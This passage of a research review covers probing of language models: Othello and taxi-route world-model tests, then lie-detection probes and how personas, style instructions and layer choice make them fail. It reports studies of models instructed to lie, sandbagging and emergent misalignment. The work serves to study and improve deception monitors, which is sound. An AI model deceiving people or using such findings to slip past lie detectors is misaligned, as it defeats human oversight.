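with $+1$ for black. Suppose the activation stores $m$ and $p$ separately and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can only add up weighted coordinates, and neither $m$ nor $p$ alone has any correlation with $c$. Training a logistic probe on colour then drives both weights to zero, which leaves a coin toss. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained were wrong between 20.4% and 23.1% of the time, depending on the layer.

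A probe with a hidden layer succeeded because it can multiply $m$ by $p$. Two linear probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, should also have worked, since $m$ and $c$ are equal on black's turns and opposite on white's.

The first linear probes failed because their labels described the board in the wrong terms. With the right labels, a linear probe was sufficient. Negative probe results are therefore hard to interpret in general, because there is no complete list of alternative descriptions to try. The 2022 edits worked even without the right description. They showed that the model used something equivalent to the board, but not the form in which the model stored it.

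The better description made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activation at each layer, without any gradient steps. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board can't fully explain how the model predicts legal moves. For each move, they noted the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the model's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when the board is nearly full, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal. Edits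 to late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board together with simpler rules.

Probes may be able to read the board from a small model even if the model doesn't use it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained Othello models of several sizes and found that probes on the first layer did about equally well in all of them. Even the one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time. But edits to the internal board in one-layer models showed that it had no causal role in choosing the next move.

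### Whether the probe or the model has learned the rules

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, separated the probe's contribution from the model's without editing anything. Their 350-million-parameter model writes short programs for a robot on an 8×8 grid. Each training example contains the grid before and after the program runs, along with the program itself, a string of 6 to 10 actions such as "move" or "turn right". The grids in between never appear. The model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks.

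Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock after each action. The examples used for probing left out the final grid, so the probes couldn't work backwards from it. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry still applies, because the probes could still pick up the list of actions and learn what each one does.

To measure how much this contributed, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the actions. "Turn right" now turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They recalculated all the in-between states under these rules and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. A probe working from a list of actions should find the two sets of rules equally hard. The model, however, had only ever trained on the original rules. If $M$ stands for the original rules and $M'$ for the changed ones,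 the part of the accuracy due to the model is

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M')$$

where the first entry gives the rules behind the model's training data and the second the rules the probe has to predict. Random labels, as in a control task, would not demand the same kind of calculation from the probe.

The difference was positive for linear probes and for probes with one or two hidden layers, but it was much smaller than the raw accuracy. For steps 6 to 10, where training programs could end, the largest probe scored about 51%, of which 15 points were due to the model. For earlier and later steps it scored about 58%, but only 7 points were due to the model. Anyone comparing only the raw scores would have concluded that the model represented the states at those earlier and later steps better.

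The choice of alternative rules matters too. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the difference was around zero. They explain that this swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of labels are very similar. A difference of zero may therefore mean the comparison was too weak. The method also needs a plausible alternative to the true rules, which is hard to find for grammar (Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb). Like any probe, it leaves open whether the model uses the robot's state when it writes a program.

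### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Othello-GPT passed a demanding causal test, but the test covered only single moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another over many steps in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every step between them. They trained one set of models on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

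All three models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of origins and destinations were valid. For the shortest-route model, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained model.

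Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the game. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and any column with space is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow many moves later.

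Their tests therefore compare whole continuations. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. The *compression* test uses two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, so exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other.

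*Distinction* takes routes that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and $B_m$ the corresponding set according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

where $D$ contains every continuation that is legal only from the first state, and $D_m$ every continuation that the model allows only after the first route. Recall is low if the model misses real differences between the states, and precision is low if it makes up differences.

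The last two columns of the table come from a detour test. At each step, with a probability of 1% or 10%, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
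| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model handles detours worse than its completion rate indicates. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so at a detour rate of 1% per token, about two-thirds of routes would have no detour. The model completed roughly that share of routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

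The other scores need more careful interpretation. A model trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%, which lowers its recall score even if it has learned the map. A low compression score is harder to excuse, but the test is very strict. If all pairs of routes were equally difficult, a model that wrongly rejected only 2.3% of continuations would still fail half the tests, because each test uses 30 continuations. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 may therefore reflect fairly rare mistakes.

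Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route could not otherwise continue. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over existing streets. For comparison, they also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map looked much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the model's map.

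Yet the same random-walk model coped well with detours, completing 97% of its routes when half of its turns could be replaced and 74% when three-quarters could. An incoherent map therefore does not always lead to fragile behaviour, and the shortest-route models may have failed partly because their training data had no examples of a driver recovering from a mistake. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the position represented inside any of these models, so it is unclear whether the models use it to choose a turn.

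### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of the original Othello models, which Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It also completed at least 96% of its games legally at every detour rate. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, so it almost never treated two ways of reaching the same board as equivalent. With 10% random detours, it completed 5% of its games legally.

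The older tests had picked up part of this difference, although Vafa and colleagues present it as one that those tests missed. The championship model's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often as the other model's, and the best probes misread 9.4% of squares, about six per board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, go too far when they cite this case as evidence that board decoding can be near-perfect in a model that is probably memorising.

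It isn't clear that championship play was the cause, because the championship model also had far fewer training games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million for the other model. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a chess model on real games, read the board from it with linear probes and edited that board. Real games can evidently produce a usable board representation, though nobody seems to have run the compression test on that model.

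Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set with the same meaning, and its compression score was only 0.21.

### World model or collection of local rules

For the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the edits and the compression test both indicate that the model's predictions depend on the board state. The remaining dispute is largely about how the model computes that state. It might use a general procedure for flipping discs, or thousands of small rules that each handle a few squares.

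The inner workings look more like small rules. Cao and colleagues summarise earlier work that traced part of the flipping rule to a neuron in an early layer. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to this part of the board, and it sometimes misfires because it doesn't depend on the discs' colours. Later layers correct the mistake. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) described each neuron with a decision tree based on the true board. According to Cao and colleagues, it found that the neurons for trapping discs were mostly in layers 5 and 6.

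None of this contradicts the editing results, because a network can compute an accurate board from many small rules and then use that board to choose moves. But a collection of rules can have gaps in positions that training rarely covered, and the model should fail more often there. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. That is consistent with late-game shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they cause the errors.

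Cao and colleagues also trained probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones. In random play, every illegal move is also very improbable, so these probes might partly detect improbability. That alone would not explain why they could also distinguish kinds of violation, such as playing on a full square and failing to trap a disc. Cao and colleagues left causal tests to future work.

Some recent results favour a more general representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model. It shows that the finding isn't peculiar to one architecture, but it doesn't show that these models use their representation of the board to choose moves.

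*MetaOthello* (2026), which trained single transformers on several variants of Othello, bears more directly on whether a model uses what it represents about the board. According to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026), the variants largely shared one representation of the board, and probes trained on one variant could guide edits in another. Separate rules for each variant would not obviously produce this.

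Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules of Othello while keeping the architecture and training the same. In one variant, players can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. In another, trapped discs don't change colour. A third combines both changes. Probes could read the board in every case, but each simplification made edits less effective.

The variant that keeps the usual placement rule but never flips discs shows how this can happen. Every game fills the same chequerboard pattern, so the colour of a disc depends only on its square. A probe that can tell which squares are full can therefore supply the colours, and the model does not need to track them. This explanation works less well for the variant that keeps flipping but lets players place discs next to their own. Colours still affect which moves are legal there, yet edits work much worse than in normal Othello. Each move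 flips only 0.27 discs in that variant, compared with 2.2 in normal Othello, so perhaps the model mostly does not need to represent the full board.

A failed edit can mislead as well. Brodjian and colleagues also trained models on Rayworld, an invented world in which two discs move across a plane and the model receives only a row of brightness values. Probes could read the discs' positions, but shifting activations along the probes' directions didn't move the discs correctly in the next frame. They then trained a separate map from the true positions to the activations and overwrote one layer with its output. The next frame showed the discs in their new places. Their analysis suggests that the edit worked because the map approximates a partly computed version of the next frame, so even this success doesn't show that the model stores the positions.

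## Truth and lying: which concept a probe tracks

The rules of Othello fix the colour of every disc, so researchers can check a board probe even on positions that no game reaches. No comparable rules determine whether a statement is true, so researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled. Settled truths are usually also widely believed, easy to look up and likely to appear in text, and a probe trained on them could track any of these properties. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists eleven alternatives to truth that a probe might track, including "true and contains no negation" and "believed by person X". A probe for any of the eleven would have scored well on the datasets used in the paper.

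### Early truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two early methods on LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small neural network on labelled statements. Trained on six topics and tested on scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes did respond to it, but they still misclassified most of the negated statements. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

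The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ minimise

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe can make both terms small without any information about truth, by giving 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one. The probe did almost exactly this at one layer, where its average output was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 57%. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide which statements were negated, but this didn't work here.

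A better rescaling might work, but it would not answer a second objection. Take any property $P$, such as "most people believe this". For every statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and widely believed" can be just as coherent as a probe for "true". Coherence alone can't single out truth.

Later researchers put negated statements into the training data of their truth probes. That deals with one rival out of eleven.

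### Separating truth from the system prompt

von Klinski and colleagues start from a common definition, on which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Applying it requires a decision about what a language model believes, since the same model can argue for a round Earth or a flat one. They settled on the *default belief*, which is what the model's ordinary helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To check it, they sampled five answers to each question.

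They then wrote 15 system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each gives the model a persona that denies known facts, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five personas are types of people who exist today, five come from fiction and five from history. The prompts describe the persona without mentioning the facts in question. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. For example, the assistant says no when asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist says yes.

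In the first test, the probes scored each answer together with the prompt that produced it. Most of the earlier probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe that detected only the word "flat-earther" could score perfectly on that persona. Several probes had been trained on data with the same flaw, because it used one system prompt to request honesty and another to request deception.

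To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers, word for word, after the persona prompt, as if the model had just written them. They call this *shared-persona prefill*. The prompt is the same for the true and the false answer, so it can't help the probe tell them apart.

The change also reverses other clues to the true answer. With the original prompts, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 83% of Llama's pairs. Under the persona prompt, the model would be unlikely to write the true answer, which also breaks character. A probe that tracks probability or obedience should therefore score the false answer higher.

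A low score here could instead occur because the probes perform poorly on any text the model did not write under that prompt. A control makes this unlikely. The average AUROC over all the probes was 0.798 when both answers were placed after the *assistant* prompt, compared with 0.778 with the original prompts and 0.676 under the shared persona.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth and a suspected confounder always predict opposite labels.

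**Likelihood.** The model is given a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. Over 16 rounds, most of the recorded answers are wrong and earn a point. The next question is whether 11 is prime, and the model assigns "No" a far higher probability than "Yes". The false answer was the more probable one in every pair in the dataset. The correct answer is printed below each question, which is a weakness because a probe could succeed by detecting a match with the printed answer.

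**Persona belief.** In the system prompt, the model is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and its reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe then scores the replies "42" and "13". Unlike in the flat-earther case, the model is not instructed to express Nora's false belief.

**Compliance.** This is the bracket dataset from earlier, in which only the wrong answer to a sum follows the formatting instruction.

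The table gives the AUROCs on Llama. It has nine rows for eight earlier probes because one of them appears in two versions.

| Training contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, inside a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
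| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, read at a follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
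| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The follow-up probe's score fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. Cooney, Africa and Irving introduced this probe in *Did you lie?* (2026). After each answer, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, which they hoped would make a lie easier to detect, and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". The same probe reached 0.991 with both answers under the assistant prompt, so it separates these sentences almost perfectly when the model isn't playing a flat-earther.

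The score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to one prompt barely changed (0.906 to 0.901). That makes sense, because the label could not be inferred from the prompt in its training data either. This probe still had the worst compliance score of all.

von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance, together with the system prompt, explain the failures under the shared persona. The compliance scores give this little support. Across the nine rows of earlier probes, the rank correlation between the compliance column and the shared-persona column is −0.18, so a probe that did badly on brackets was no more likely to do badly on personas. Perhaps following a formatting rule and staying in character are different enough inside the model that a test of one is a poor test of the other.

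### Training data in which the truth disobeys

The new probe starts from the second row of the table, with plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words inside a chat, and adds chemical symbols as a third topic. The main addition is a set of *forced-opposite* questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. Of the probability the model gives to these two answers, more than 99% goes to the false one. In these examples, the true answer is improbable and giving it would violate the system prompt, so a probe that treats probable or obedient answers as honest gets them wrong.

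The probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the perfect scores aren't very surprising, because they chose the training data to break these confounders. The persona result is more informative, since the training data contain no flat-earthers or wizards.

Part of the improvement came from reading a different token. The plain-text probe in the first row read the last token of each statement. Reading the token that marks the end of the model's turn instead raised its shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898 with the same training statements. Putting the statements in a chat changed this to 0.885, and the forced-opposite questions raised it to 0.975, even without the chemical symbols. On the compliance test, by contrast, the questions mattered more than the token. The forced-opposite questions raised the score from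 0.105 to 1.000, while the change of token raised it only from 0.070 to 0.164.

Fictional personas remained the hardest case, with one of them scoring lowest in each of the three models. For the British wizard on Gemma 3, the shared-persona AUROC was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds so thoroughly that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. On Gemma 3, the older probe trained on replies to one prompt scored slightly higher overall than the new one (0.934 against 0.900).

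These datasets also can't rule out that a probe tracks what the assistant would say rather than what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the assistant answered incorrectly, because they wanted to test whether a probe recovers information the model demonstrably has. In the remaining questions, the true answer is therefore always the one the assistant would give. Separating the two explanations would take questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong without any incentive to lie.

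### A probe that passed every confounder test

On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored only 0.171 under the shared persona, although it scored 1.000 with the original prompts, on likelihood and on persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. Those four high scores alone would have given good reason to trust it.

Because the ranking was so clearly inverted, the probe must have been tracking something that the three tests had not set against truth. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find. One candidate is the question itself. If the model answers it in character, a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is flat should deny lying, and one who has just called it round should admit to lying. The test with Nora would miss this, because it describes her belief from the outside and tells the model that it need not share that belief. Counting the model's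 "yes" and "no" replies would test this explanation. The wording of the question might matter too. *Did you lie?* reports that asking whether the answer was truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79 on an ordinary set of lies, but this is weak evidence about role-play.

Gemma 4 also produced the opposite case. The probe made from "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, so it ranked Nora's false answer above the true one almost every time. Yet it scored 0.916 under the shared persona, where tracking the persona's belief should have led to a very low score.

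Passing a set of confounder tests rules out only the confounders tested, and only in the form tested. Each of these three datasets has 200 to 400 examples, and the published examples are all simple questions about numbers. A probe can pass the test on Nora's arithmetic but fail one on a Ptolemaic astronomer's view of the Sun, even though both involve a persona with a false belief.

### Pirates, poets and failed lies

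The style of an answer can also be a confounder. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using 1,000 factual questions that each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. The AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as to write like a pirate or in a flat, robotic monotone. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485, about chance, for 27 billion.

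Kumar retrained the probes for two of the models with four of the styles added to the training data, then tested them on the other four styles. Detection recovered to 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the entire collapse.

The numbers only partly support this, because the second experiment also read the 27-billion model at a different layer, 34 instead of 27. On the four held-out styles, the results were:

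| Probe on the 27-billion model | Mean AUROC on four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, no styles in training | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, no styles in training | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, four styles in training | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The varied data may have helped indirectly, since Kumar picked layer 34 while training the new probes, but a probe trained only on ordinary prose already worked quite well there. The supposed disadvantage of larger models also disappeared, with the larger model scoring 0.921 and the smaller one 0.916. Varied training data improved the score by about 0.06, but the signal was readable without it.

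A more serious doubt is what the probes detect, whatever the style. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. The model had been told to lie and had apparently failed. The probe scored failed and successful lies almost the same, with AUROCs of 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar sorted the answers crudely, only searching each one for the correct string. One answer that gave "World War II" counted as a successful lie because the string was "WWII". But such errors would have to be very common to explain scores this close together.

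The simplest reading, which Kumar also favours, is that the probe detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Training on more styles doesn't remove this system-prompt confounder, because the prompt for a lying pirate still differs from the prompt for a truthful one. Such a probe could be useful for detecting deceptive instructions, and Kumar points out that an intention to deceive might be what is worth monitoring. However, it would be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is false.

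Researchers can instead define lies more strictly when labeling data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, in which a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This excludes failed lies and honest mistakes. However, every lie still comes with an instruction to deceive, so the instruction remains a possible confounder.

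### From one kind of deception to another

Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar's probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on the 27-billion-parameter model when he applied it to answers that contradict the model's estimate of the truth.

The different kinds of deception may still have something in common. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested it on two insider trading datasets and one of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on the trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred well. A probe trained only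 on role-play, using 8 to 15 of these components, reached 0.929 on the harder trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging.

So the activations did contain directions that worked across datasets, but ordinary training had put the probe's weight on others. The search for these directions used labelled examples from the target dataset, which nobody has for a new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component and rate how widely it would apply. The components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap on the trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any of these components during a run, and they call their account of what the components encode descriptive, not causal.

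In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a truth probe that perfectly identified false statements would miss this kind of deception.

### Whose belief counts under role-play

The AUROCs in the persona tests depend on the choice to grade by the assistant's belief. Under the shared persona, the assistant and the persona disagree on every question, so grading by the persona's belief would turn an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. The follow-up probe's 0.328 on Llama and 0.171 on Gemma 4 would become 0.672 and 0.829. The new probe's 0.976 would become 0.024, making it the worst lie detector in the table.

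von Klinski and colleagues give a practical reason for their choice. A person who reads a falsehood is exposed to the same falsehood whatever role the model was playing. That is a good reason to want a detector for such statements, but a weaker one for calling them lies. Nobody accuses an actor of lying on stage, and on this definition a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request lies whenever it speaks in character about the shape of the Earth.

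Experiments can partly answer whether role-play changes anything besides a model's words. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures and applied truth probes to claims that are false today but that the person would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They rescaled the probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

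System prompts and in-context examples changed the models' outputs but hardly affected the probes' readings of truth. Training could affect those readings more. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Rise in probe score | Stands by the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
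| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself. In emergent misalignment, models trained on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, also tend to behave badly on unrelated topics. The last row is not strictly comparable because it uses different false statements, and its value of 0.28 is only for the statements about historical atrocities, where the effect was strongest.

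Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a prompted persona is mostly a performance, while some kinds of training begin to change what the model treats as true. If they are right, this helps to justify grading by the assistant's belief in the prompted case, since the assistant's view of the facts seems to persist while it plays the role. That definition stops being useful after enough training, when the assistant may consistently assert the false claim with no incentive to lie. The false claim is then the model's default belief, so repeating it is no longer a lie.

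The evidence comes from probes, however, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A Darwin prompt presumably makes talk of the aether more likely. They also used much the same kind of plain-text probe that scored only 0.607 under the shared persona. That comparison may be unfair, because von Klinski and colleagues read their version at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues found that on Llama such a probe is at chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30 but reaches 0.92 at layer 56, the source of most of their main Llama results. The 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from layer 30, and the figure at layer 56 is 0.20.

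von Klinski and colleagues raise another objection, which is that the statements stood in the user's part of the conversation, so it is unclear whether the model would have asserted them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the results did not change significantly when they moved the statements to the model's part. The behavioural tests also agree with the probes to some extent. The model stood by a claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of the time when it was one above. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it appeared for 14 of the 15 personas.

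That correlation is the best evidence in this work that a model uses what a truth probe reads, but it is weak. A claim's plausibility could raise its probe score and also make it easier to defend, without either one causing the other. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he believes his own tips and buys shares accordingly. In the same way, a probe might extract accurate truth values from activations that the model uses for something else. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt a condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the pattern in its task. None of the tests on negations, personas or pirates changes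 an activation, so none of them can show that the condition holds. Other researchers have made models more truthful by pushing activations along a truth direction, but success with one direction does not show that a model uses the different direction another probe reads.

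## Directions that detect a concept and directions that change behaviour

Researchers often steer a model along the direction that a probe has found. If steering has little effect, the model may not use the concept, or the probe may have been tracking a confounder, as many lie probes do. Even if the probe reads the right concept and the model uses it, the best direction for reading that concept may be a poor one for changing it.

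### From the best probe to the mean difference

Earlier studies mostly compared two fixed directions, a trained probe and the mean difference. One of them was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods. As Sadeghi and Becker summarise it, the two directions can detect a concept equally well but still have different effects as interventions, and the mean difference is a strong baseline. Sadeghi and Becker went further and tested a whole family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

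$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label, and which coordinates vary together. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points almost exactly along the mean difference. When $\lambda$ is zero, $w_\lambda$ is the *Fisher discriminant*, which separates the classes as widely as possible relative to the spread within them. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

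A real activation vector usually has more coordinates than the dataset has examples, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse and $\lambda$ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance of a coordinate.

An invented example with two coordinates shows why the ends of the family differ. Suppose the first coordinate averages +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but also rises with the length of the review. The second coordinate reflects only length and has the same average in both classes. Let

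$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

For Gaussian classes, the formula gives:

| $\lambda$ | Direction (length 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.53, −0.85) | 0.991 |
| $\tau$ = 0.625 | (0.91, −0.42) | 0.956 |
| $10\tau$ | (1.00, −0.06) | 0.926 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.921 |

The best probe puts most of its weight on a coordinate that records length and carries no information about sentiment by itself. The probe uses this coordinate to estimate how much of the first coordinate is due to length, and subtracts that part. Adding the probe vector to the activations, however, mostly changes the length coordinate. If the rest of the model responds only to the first coordinate, adding the probe vector has 53% of the effect of adding a mean-difference vector with the same norm.

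The geometry alone doesn't determine which direction steers better, though. If later layers correct for length exactly as the probe does, a push along the probe has nearly twice the effect of one along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker give a general identity, $\Sigma_h w_{\mathrm{LDA}} \propto \Delta\mu$, where $w_{\mathrm{LDA}}$ is the Fisher discriminant and $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations pooled, so examples with higher probe scores differ on average along $\Delta\mu$, not along the probe direction. This explains why the two directions differ, but only an experiment can show which one a particular model responds to.

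### Steering with a fixed budget for side effects

A direction can look better at steering simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

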